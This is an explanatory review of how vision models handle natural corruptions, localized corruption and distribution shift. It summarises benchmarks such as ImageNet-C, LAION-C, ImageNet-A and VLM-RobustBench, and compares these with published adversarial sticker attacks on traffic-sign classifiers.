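# Natural Corruptions and Distribution Shift in Vision Models, on the Whole Image and in Part of It

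## What are natural corruptions, distribution shift and worst-case perturbations?

A computer vision model is a program that takes in an image and returns a description of it, such as the name of the main object or a map of which parts are road and which are sky. Nearly all current models are neural networks. Engineers train a network by running many labeled images through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, rather than by writing rules for recognizing a car. The trained network can be very accurate on new images that resemble the training images, but its accuracy often drops on images that differ from them. Robustness researchers study how far it drops and for which differences.

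Many of these differences have ordinary causes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists examples such as grainy noise in low light, frost on a lens or window, blur from a fast-moving camera, and JPEG compression artifacts. These are natural corruptions, meaning changes to the image that nobody chose in order to make a model fail.

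A car with a forward camera approaches the same stop sign on three different days. On the first day, fog makes the whole image pale. On the second, the air is clear, but grease on the lens blurs a spot near the bottom of the image and leaves the rest sharp. On the third, the air and the lens are both clean, but somebody has put black and white stickers on the sign after computing which shapes and positions would make a sign-recognition model output "speed limit".

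The fog and the grease would look the same if the car ran different software, but the stickers would not, because someone designed them by searching for a change that makes a particular model fail. Such a change, found within a set limit, is a worst-case perturbation (mostly called "adversarial" in the literature). The scenes also differ in extent. Fog covers the whole image, whereas the grease is a localized corruption, which changes only part of it. The greasy lens resembles the fog in its cause and the stickers in its extent, so comparing it with each of them helps to separate the effect of cause from the effect of extent.

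Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. Their target classifier gave the wrong label they had aimed for in 100% of lab images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The team had built that classifier itself, though, and production cars have proved harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried this attack and later ones on four commercial vehicle models, computing the patterns on public models because the cars' software is closed. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 test combinations and worked every time in the other two. One likely reason is that the cars' software stores a detected sign until the car has driven past, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work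 at every moment when the software could detect it.

### Average case and worst case

Let $f$ be a classifier, a model that takes an image $x$ and returns one label. Let $D$ be the distribution that its training examples came from, meaning the probability of each possible pair of an image $x$ and its correct label $y$. (Nobody can write $D$ down for photographs, but a large collection of them serves as a sample.) Ordinary accuracy is the probability that $f$ is right about a fresh example from $D$:

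$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

A corruption function $c$ turns a clean image into a corrupted one, for instance by painting simulated fog over it. Given a set $C$ of such functions, Hendrycks and Dietterich, whose ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 types of corruption to a standard collection of photographs, define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

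Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy across corruptions, with weights meant to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of foggy images, 70% of blurred ones and 30% of noisy ones. If the three corruptions are equally common, its corruption robustness is 60%. If 60% of the corrupted images are foggy, 30% blurred and 10% noisy, its corruption robustness is 72%.

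Against this average they set the usual measure of adversarial robustness:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a list of small amounts to add to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and the budget $b$ is the largest size allowed. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value. With a budget of 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, no pixel value can change by more than 8, which a person would hardly notice. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any allowed $\delta$ can produce.

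Where the minimum stands makes a difference. Read literally, this formula applies one $\delta$ to all images. The more standard version lets the attacker tailor the change to each image, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it with the worst case inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

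$L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, $\theta$ is the model's internal numbers, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes. The versions can give different accuracies. Suppose there are two images and two allowed changes, where one change causes an error only on the first image and the other only on the second. Applying the same change to both images leaves accuracy at 50%, while choosing the worst change for each image lowers it to zero.

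No one can try every $\delta$, so researchers run an attack. The standard one, projected gradient descent, shifts the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls them back inside the budget if they have left it, and repeats. When an attack finds no error, a better search still might, so measured worst-case accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

One measure is an average and the other a minimum, but they also cover different changes. Fog can change most pixels by far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow, and the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes variation from lighting, weather or camera defects as possibly unbounded. It also trains models against the worst natural conditions, such as the most damaging version of a change in weather, so a worst-case search need not be limited to faint perturbations. If a model scores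 60% on corruptions and 40% under attack, those scores alone don't show which cause is more dangerous.

### Corruption in part of the image

For the grease on the lens one also has to record where the change is. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, do this with a mask $M$, a grid of the same height and width as the image, with a 1 at every pixel in the corrupted region and a 0 everywhere else. The locally corrupted image is

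$$x_M = c(x)\cdot M + x\cdot(1-M)$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where $M$ is 1, the second term vanishes and the pixel comes from the corrupted image. Where $M$ is 0, the original pixel survives.

In this example, a piece of an image, five pixels wide and three high, shows a thin dark post (brightness 60) against a bright wall (210). A crude blur, $c$, replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its left and right neighbours. At the edge, a pixel's own value replaces that of its missing neighbour. The mask covers the middle of the lower two rows.

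| Row | Original $x$ | Blurred $c(x)$ | Mask $M$ | Result $x_M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 210, 210, 60, 210, 210 | 210, 160, 160, 160, 210 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 210, 210, 60, 210, 210 |
| Middle | 210, 210, 60, 210, 210 | 210, 160, 160, 160, 210 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 210, 160, 160, 160, 210 |
| Bottom | 210, 210, 60, 210, 210 | 210, 160, 160, 160, 210 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 210, 160, 160, 160, 210 |

At the centre of the middle row, the equation gives 160·1 + 60·0 = 160. For the pixel directly above, it gives 160·0 + 60·1 = 60. The top of the post stays sharp, and the part below blurs into a wide grey smear. Six of the fifteen pixels lie in the corrupted region, so the corruption ratio is 0.4. If $M$ is 1 everywhere, the second term is 0 for every pixel and $x_M = c(x)$. Whole-image corruption, as in the fog example, is therefore the special case with a ratio of 1.

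The mask is a crude model of grease on a lens, because its grid of ones and zeros has a hard edge and real grease fades out gradually. The corrupted region also need not be a single spot. In their tests of natural corruptions, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues divide each image into blocks and corrupt each block with a probability equal to the chosen ratio, which usually scatters the damage over the scene.

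The stickers fit the same equation with $x+\delta$ in place of $c(x)$. Eykholt and colleagues used a mask of zeros and ones to keep their perturbation on the surface of the sign and give it the outline of graffiti. Because the area is so small, an attacker may not need to keep the change faint, and some experiments let the pixels inside the mask take any value. These experiments limit the area of the change instead, and the result is clearly visible.

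### Changes in quality and changes in content

Distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is given in use. The difference can be in image quality, as when fog or grease degrades the picture of a scene that may be familiar. It can also be in content. A model can fail on a flawless picture because it shows something unfamiliar, such as an animal the model has no class for or a truck lying on its side.

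Researchers often divide distribution shift according to whether the classes change. Semantic shift introduces new classes, while covariate shift keeps the same classes but changes other features of the images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a driving system trained to recognize cars by day. For that system, a bicycle is a semantic shift and a car at night is a covariate shift. Both can occur together, as might happen when a car takes a tunnel because the bridge on its planned route is closed (*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025).

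This division does not match the one between quality and content. The overturned truck is still a truck, so it falls under covariate shift along with fog and blur, although nothing is wrong with the image. The benchmark *OOD-CV* (2021) concentrates on cases like the truck and separates unusual shape, pose, texture, surroundings and weather, on the grounds that each can vary independently. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) adds partly hidden objects. "Out-of-distribution object" is the usual term for an object of an unknown class, or one of a known class in an appearance or setting that the training data hardly covered. Weather does not fit neatly into one category, because snow in the air obscures a car and snow on the ground changes its surroundings.

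Whether a corruption is a distribution shift depends on the training data. The definition of corruption robustness in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) requires that the training distribution contain none of the corruptions in the test. That was a reasonable assumption for models trained on ImageNet, a curated collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It is much less reasonable for models trained on images scraped from the web in bulk, because such collections include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C*. For these models, a blurred photograph is still a natural corruption but may no longer be a distribution shift, and a good score on blurred photographs may reflect exposure to them in training more than an ability to handle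 unfamiliar images.

### Models, tasks and the word "patch"

Most of the experiments use one of two designs. A convolutional network passes filters over the image, each computing its output from a small neighbourhood, often three pixels by three. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so each value can depend on a wider area of the image, seven pixels across after three such layers. A blurred spot therefore affects only nearby values in the first layer, but can affect more distant ones in later layers.

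*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which starts by cutting the image into squares. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into squares of 16 by 16 gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 input patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds information about its position. In the next step, called attention, the network computes a score for each patch's relation to each of the others, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and mixes in information from all the patches in proportion to those weights. The network uses squares because relating 196 patches to one another takes about 38,000 scores, while relating single pixels would take about 2.5 billion. A blurred spot can therefore influence the numbers for every patch from the first layer on, but it has little influence if its weights are small.

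Either design can be used for different tasks. Image classification assigns one label to a whole image, while semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel. A street scene of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels therefore gets about two million labels. Because each pixel has its own label, researchers can count errors separately inside and outside a corrupted region, which they cannot do with one label for the whole image.

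"Patch" has several meanings, and *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) uses three of them. An input patch is one of the squares into which a vision transformer divides every image. A naturally corrupted patch is an area to which the experimenters have applied noise, blur or a similar corruption. "Corrupted region" is a safer name, because the area need not match the transformer's grid. For example, a corrupted square of 32 by 32 pixels can cover four input patches. An adversarial patch is a region whose pixels someone has optimized to make a model fail. The stickers on the stop sign are a printed version.

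### The claim in dispute

Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2019 that work on worst-case perturbations had become so popular that people often used "adversarial robustness" to mean robustness in general. One argument against this emphasis is that natural corruptions and unfamiliar objects harm vision models more than worst-case perturbations do.

The claim assumes that these are separate problems. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) does treat distribution shift, noisy or distorted inputs, and adversarial attacks as separate requirements. But *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors on randomly noisy images and errors under attack are two forms of the same phenomenon. If that is right, a model's weaknesses to noise and to attack are partly the same, and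 ranking them makes less sense than it seems to.

"More harm" is also ambiguous. It could mean a larger drop in accuracy when the change is present, in which case the answer depends on the severity of the fog, the attacker's budget and the share of the image each one covers. Or it could mean more errors over a year of driving, in which case the answer also depends on how often a car encounters fog, a dirty lens, an overturned truck or a sign with optimized stickers.

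## How much does accuracy fall when the whole image is corrupted?

Most figures for whole-image corruption come from ImageNet-C or from datasets that copy its design. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 simulated corruptions to each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Three corruptions add noise, and four blur the image (defocus, frosted glass, motion, and the zoom blur of a camera moving quickly towards an object). Another four are classed as weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and the last four as digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, so each photograph appears in 75 versions, for a total of 3.75 million images.

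Corruption can be hard to notice at the lowest severities, and at the highest it sometimes destroys the object in the image. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, leaves out severity 5 for that reason. Some of the errors models make at the highest severities are therefore ones that anyone would make.

Hendrycks and Dietterich allow a network to train on clean ImageNet photographs and other data but discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, because a network trained on those could score well without handling new ones any better. For tuning, they supply four other corruptions, including spatter from rain or mud on the lens.

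### Corruption error

Fog usually hides more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If $\bar E_c(f)$ is the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities, its corruption error is

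$$\text{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar E_c(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

In the 2019 results, AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, gets 23.9% wrong. ResNet-50's corruption error ranges from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. Its mCE is 76.7, which means it makes roughly 77 errors on corrupted images for every 100 that AlexNet makes. On clean images it makes only 55 for every 100, so corruption removes much of its advantage over AlexNet.

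A second measure, relative corruption error, counts only the errors that corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar E_c(f) - E_{\text{clean}}(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet}) - E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

If AlexNet's error under some corruption averages 77% over the five severities, a corruption error of 76.7 means that ResNet-50 misclassifies 59.1% of the images. The corruption would then have added 33.5 percentage points to AlexNet's error and 35.2 to ResNet-50's. The ratio of ResNet-50's increase to AlexNet's, called the relative corruption error, is 105%. ResNet-50's measured average over the 15 types, its relative mCE, is also 105.0. ResNet-50 did better than AlexNet on corrupted images because it was more accurate overall, although corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the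 two designs.

Relative mCE can mislead on its own. A classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under corruption, so it gets a perfect score of 0. The finding of no progress didn't hold for every network of the time. ResNeXt-101, a larger network in the same experiments, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, for instance by sliding the picture one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the top label changes. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changed its label in 15.6% of pairs that differed only slightly in scale. The measure doesn't use the correct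 label, so a classifier that gives the same wrong label to every frame gets a perfect score.

### Finding objects and labelling pixels

A driving system has to find the cars and pedestrians in a scene, which is harder than naming one main object. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the same 15 corruptions and five severities to three detection datasets. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. They averaged this score over all corruptions and severities, then divided it by the score on clean images to get the share of performance that remains.

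On corrupted images, Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, kept 60% of its clean score on Pascal VOC, a dataset of fairly simple photographs (from 80.5 to 48.6). It kept 50% on COCO, whose scenes are more varied, and only 33% on the street scenes of Cityscapes (from 36.4 to 12.2). Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes as a reason for the larger drop. The three percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the Pascal score uses a looser rule for when a predicted box counts as correct.

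Here too, how much progress there seems to be depends on the measure. On COCO, corruption lowered the score of Hybrid Task Cascade, the strongest detector tested, from 50.6 to 32.7, and that of Faster R-CNN from 36.3 to 18.2. The two lost almost the same number of points, 17.9 and 18.1. But Hybrid Task Cascade looks much more robust when measured by the share of its clean score it kept, which was 65%, against 50% for Faster R-CNN.

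Michaelis and colleagues compared the average pixel change of each corruption type with the share of performance that survived it, and found a weak positive correlation (0.45), meaning that models tended to keep more of their performance under corruptions that changed the pixels more. With only 15 corruption types, this is weak evidence that larger changes do less harm, but it counts against any simple rule that they do more. Impulse noise, for example, does drastic damage while altering only a few pixels, whereas fog and brightness shift nearly every pixel but leave local structure in place.

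Detectors were also tested in real conditions, on video frames from American roads. A detector trained on clear-weather frames scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Many of the "rainy" frames show little more than a wet road, so the rain score is weak evidence that the detector stays accurate in a downpour. A detector trained on daytime frames fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night. These losses are much smaller than the simulated corruptions suggest, partly because the simulations include severities that drivers seldom meet.

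*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions* (Kamann and Rother, 2020) reports a similar test for semantic segmentation on Cityscapes. The score is mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct map assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, and the results are averaged over classes. The table shows two of the models tested, DeepLabv3+ and the Gated-Shape CNN, which had the best score on clean images. Each figure is an average over severities, excluding the two strongest for noise.

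| Condition | DeepLabv3+ (Xception-71) | Gated-Shape CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| Realistic lens blur | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| Fog | 64.1 | 67.9 |
| Defocus blur | 60.9 | 58.4 |
| Brightness-dependent noise | 50.2 | 29.7 |
| JPEG compression | 40.2 | 12.0 |
| Snow | 18.8 | 12.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9 | 5.5 |

Averaging these rows would hide most of what matters to an engineer. Both models are nearly unaffected by one kind of blur and almost useless under Gaussian noise. The model that is more accurate on clean images is far less accurate than the other under noise and compression.

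### How realistic are the simulations?

Kamann and Rother designed the corruptions in two rows of the table because they found the usual ones too simple. Gaussian noise disturbs every part of the image equally, but a real camera produces more noise in dark areas than in bright ones, so their noise model does the same. For lens blur, they used optical design software to model a typical car camera, whose images lose sharpness away from the centre. Both corruptions do much less damage than their standard counterparts. The severities don't match across types, so part of the difference may come from a milder setting, but the gap between 14.9 and 50.2 is a good reason to distrust conclusions about "noise" that are based on one formula.

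Kar, Yeo and colleagues, in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, object that the standard programs ignore distance. When a camera moves sideways, a nearby tree smears more than a distant hill, but ImageNet-C's motion blur smears both equally. Their benchmark has 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth of the scene, either measured or estimated by another model. For fog they use a standard optical formula:

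$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1-t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

$R(x)$ is the clean pixel, $A$ is the light scattered by the fog, $d(x)$ is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and $\beta$ sets how thick the fog is. With $\beta$ at 0.02 per metre, 82% of the light from a car 10 metres away gets through, but only 14% from a car 100 metres away. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on a version of Cityscapes with realistic fog of this thickness, and it kept 51% of its clean score.

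Kar and colleagues checked the realism of their focus effects by comparing them with versions made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for photorealistic imagery. For a model that estimates surface orientation, errors on the two versions correlated strongly (0.80). The correlation was much weaker between After Effects and ImageNet-C's uniform defocus blur. After Effects also simulates the blur, so this check doesn't compare the effects with real photographs.

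Small models still score low on the depth-aware corruptions. *Later Is Better* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation vision transformers need by processing fewer image tokens, tested two small transformers on ImageNet photographs with 12 of these corruptions at severity 5. Both averaged about 42% accuracy overall and about 16% on images with bit errors, which imitate a faulty video transmission.

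ImageNet-C also has no corruption that puts one object in front of another, although this happens in almost every street scene. Kar and colleagues produce natural occlusion by moving a virtual camera through a scanned room until, for example, a plant hides part of a fridge. One of their segmentation models segmented the fridge about equally well until half of it was hidden, but its results for a couch got steadily worse as more of the couch was hidden. Blanking out random squares, the usual substitute, could not show this difference because the squares are placed without regard to what is in the scene.

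Another criticism is that the corruption types overlap. mCE gives each of the 15 types the same weight, so the three kinds of noise together count three times as much as fog, whether or not noise is three times as common on the road. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that people coped about equally well with all kinds of noise, and about equally well with most kinds of blur. Models responded differently even to Gaussian and uniform noise, which differ only in how the random values are distributed. Kar and colleagues found only a modest average correlation (0.32) between a model's errors under different standard corruptions. The types therefore overlap less for models than for people, and removing those that look alike to people could hide real weaknesses in models.

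### Comparison with people

Shen and colleagues ran their experiment because ImageNet-C's five fixed severities cover the range of visible change unevenly. They used visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of an image's information survives a change, and subtracted it from 1. The resulting scale runs from 0 for an untouched image to 1 for one with nothing left to recognize. On this scale, ImageNet-C covers only 33% of the range for motion blur and frosted-glass blur, and 59% for brightness, the best-covered of the nine types they checked. It has almost no Gaussian-noise images that score below 0.5, so two models can swap places in the ranking once a test includes mild noise.

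Shen and colleagues then sampled the whole range of visual damage for 14 corruptions and recruited 7,718 people online. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories, such as dog or boat. To get one score per corruption, they fitted a curve of accuracy against visual damage and averaged it over the full range. No model matched people's accuracy everywhere. The vision transformers came closest, and the gap was largest for blur. A standard ResNet-50 reached about 57% of the human score under frosted-glass blur and 52% under frost. Under Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people, but only above 0.85 on the damage scale, where human accuracy had already collapsed.

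The short viewing time is meant to make the comparison fair, since these models process an image in a single pass. It probably also lowers the human scores. A driver looking through fog has more than a fifth of a second, so in practice the gap between people and models may be wider than the experiment shows.

### Web-scale training and LAION-C

Scores on ImageNet-C have since improved greatly. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which learned from images without labels. With a simple classifier on top, it gets 88.4% of clean ImageNet photographs right, and its corruption error on ImageNet-C is 19.6, the lowest in the paper's comparison. SigLIP 2, which Google trained on images paired with text, has 30.0. If AlexNet's average error is again about 77%, DINOv3 gets roughly 15% of corrupted images and 11.6%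 of clean ones wrong. Corruption would then add fewer than four percentage points to its error, compared with 35 for ResNet-50.

Part of that improvement may come from exposure to the same corruptions in web-scale training sets. To test models on less familiar images, Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six distortions that hardly ever appear online:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar average colour.
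- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts pieces of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes scatters up to 1,000 figures over the scene.
- Stickers pastes small pieces of other photographs over it.

They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, and tested 58 vision models along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal models from 2024. They also showed 19 people each image for 2.5 seconds in a laboratory. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score about 6%.

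| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
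| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest average of any model and beat the best person by 12 points. Its lead comes entirely from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover up parts of the image. Stickers hide 66% of the object at the weakest setting and 92% at the strongest, so Li and colleagues suspect that models guess from the background still visible. Recognizing a boat from a strip of water helps when there are only 16 possible answers, but it would be less useful in driving, where a car has to know where objects are.

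The distorted images still contain usable information despite the low scores. When Li and colleagues further trained another large transformer on images with these exact distortions, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers.

Models may do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C partly because LAION-C is harder, since even people average only 47% on it. A direct comparison of the image sets gives better evidence for the exposure argument. Li and colleagues used another vision model's internal features to measure how far each set is from a web-scale training collection, and the distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also searched the collection and found close matches to ImageNet-C's corruptions. Exposure therefore very likely explains part of the progress on ImageNet-C, though nobody has separated its effect from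 those of larger models and better training. EVA-G scores more than three times as high as ResNet-50 on distortions that neither was likely trained on, which suggests that some of the progress is general.

Exposure to corruptions during training is not a defect for an engineer who expects fog and grease, since a model that learned to handle blur from many blurred images still handles it. However, a high ImageNet-C score doesn't guarantee that a model will handle corruptions missing from its training images. LAION-C tests this with distortions that no camera or weather produces, so its scores don't estimate performance on the road.

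### Models that answer questions about images

Multimodal models combine a vision network with a language model to answer questions about a picture. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found them fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because such images are frequent in their training data. It also tested corruptions that affect them more, and compared the damage to a model's internal image representation with the damage to its answers. The answers appeared to degrade less, but this is only partly reassuring, because much of the visual information failed to reach the answers even when the image was clean.

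A more recent test also shows small effects. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) reports one model's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, under five corruptions at three severities. Without any repair to the images or the model, accuracy is between 56.8% and 61.3% in 14 of the 15 settings, and 55.3% under the strongest Gaussian blur. Under overexposure, accuracy rises with severity, from 56.8% to 60.5%, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

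*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested much more widely and found some large failures. It covered 11 models with openly available weights in 133 settings (42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven simple changes such as turning the image upside down). On MMBench, one of its two question sets, answers depend heavily on the image, and accuracy averages 47 points higher with the picture than without it. On the other, MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions, the picture adds only 12 points, so a model that can't make out the image can still do nearly as well.

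On MMBench, between 64% and 91% of low-severity corruptions, depending on the model, lowered accuracy by at most one point. But upsampling, which resamples the image to a different resolution, lowered accuracy by up to 34 points at its highest setting, and strong elastic stretching lowered it nearly as much. Qwen3-VL-30B, an Alibaba model that answered 90.7% of questions correctly with uncorrupted images, lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in only five of the 133 settings. An average would make it look almost unaffected, but it lost 29 points in the worst setting.

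Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models cope well with changes in colour and light and badly with changes in spatial structure. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild frosted-glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. But the glass blur did less damage as it went from mild to medium to strong, so the cause could as easily be the severity settings as the models. The evidence from upsampling and elastic stretching is more solid, because both greatly reduced accuracy in every model family at their highest settings.

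The model families differed more on noise. Strong shot noise, the grain that comes from light arriving in separate particles, lowered accuracy by 12.9 points for Google's Gemma model and 5.1 points for the Qwen models. Size doesn't explain this difference, since Gemma has 12 billion parameters and the smallest Qwen model has four billion. All the models tested have 30 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to the much larger commercial systems of late 2026.

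## How do models fare on objects and scenes unlike their training data?

When a clear picture shows something unlike the training data, a model can go wrong in two ways. It may mislabel an object from one of its classes, for instance by labelling an overturned truck as a building. It may also confidently label an object that fits none of its classes, as when a system with no kangaroo class labels a kangaroo as a pedestrian.

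Unlike the truck, the kangaroo has no correct label on the model's list. The list also has no entry for "none of these", so the best a classifier can do is report low confidence. Most classifiers divide a total of 1 among their classes and use the largest share as the confidence, so low confidence means the total is spread thinly across the classes.

### Photographs that a model got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a test set for each failure from unmodified photographs. For ImageNet-A, which tests known classes, they chose 200 ImageNet classes that would be a serious error to confuse with one another. They downloaded pictures of these classes from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, then ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They deleted the picture if either network classified any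 crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They allowed each confusion (such as Persian cat with lynx) at most 15 times so that no common mistake would dominate the set. Finally, they selected clear pictures of a single object by hand.

The dragonfly class started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, a limit on how often the same confusion could repeat left 1,452, and the team picked 80 of those. The full dataset has 7,500 images.

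DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and the researchers estimated their own accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%. Because the filtering did not use DenseNet-121, its low score is good evidence that different networks share weaknesses. Some errors also vary from frame to frame. In pictures of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

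ImageNet-O tests models on images from classes they were not trained on. It was built from a larger collection, ImageNet-22K, by removing everything in the standard 1,000 classes and keeping pictures that ResNet-50 still assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. One example is a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not among the 1,000 classes, although triceratops is. A final selection by hand left 2,000 images.

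The ImageNet-O score, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model's low confidence picks out unknown objects mixed with ordinary photographs. The mixture has five ordinary photographs for every unknown object, so a random ranking scores about 16.7% and a perfect one 100%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and DenseNet-121 16.1%, so their confidence was no use for picking out the unknown objects in this mixture.

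As with corruptions, what counts as unfamiliar depends on the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against using ImageNet-O for models trained on ImageNet-22K, because those models have already seen the "unknown" classes, which makes the test trivial. For the same reason, it is a poor fit for models trained on much of the web.

### What the selection implies

ImageNet-A is a selection of unusually hard pictures. The first filter alone removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures, and the later steps removed nearly all of the rest. DenseNet-121's score of 2% therefore doesn't mean that it fails on 98% of unusual photographs, and the score is little guide to how often such pictures would turn up in ordinary camera use.

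Selecting images that ResNet-50 misclassified also makes ImageNet-A scores specific to one generation of networks. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet models on 213 test conditions and found a sharp bend in the ImageNet-A results at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to chance (0.5% for 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary photographs came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. On test sets built without such a filter, the initial drop was smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly. A low first score on a filtered set is therefore weak evidence that the problem will last. DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained only on standard ImageNet, soon reached 28.2% on ImageNet-A.

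Comparisons with people need similar care, because a test set filtered to be hard for networks but not for people favours people. About half the images in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) fooled a network called EfficientNet during selection, so the paper also compares people and networks separately on the images that EfficientNet recognized. The contrast between 90% and 2% on ImageNet-A has no such control.

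### The same test for detectors

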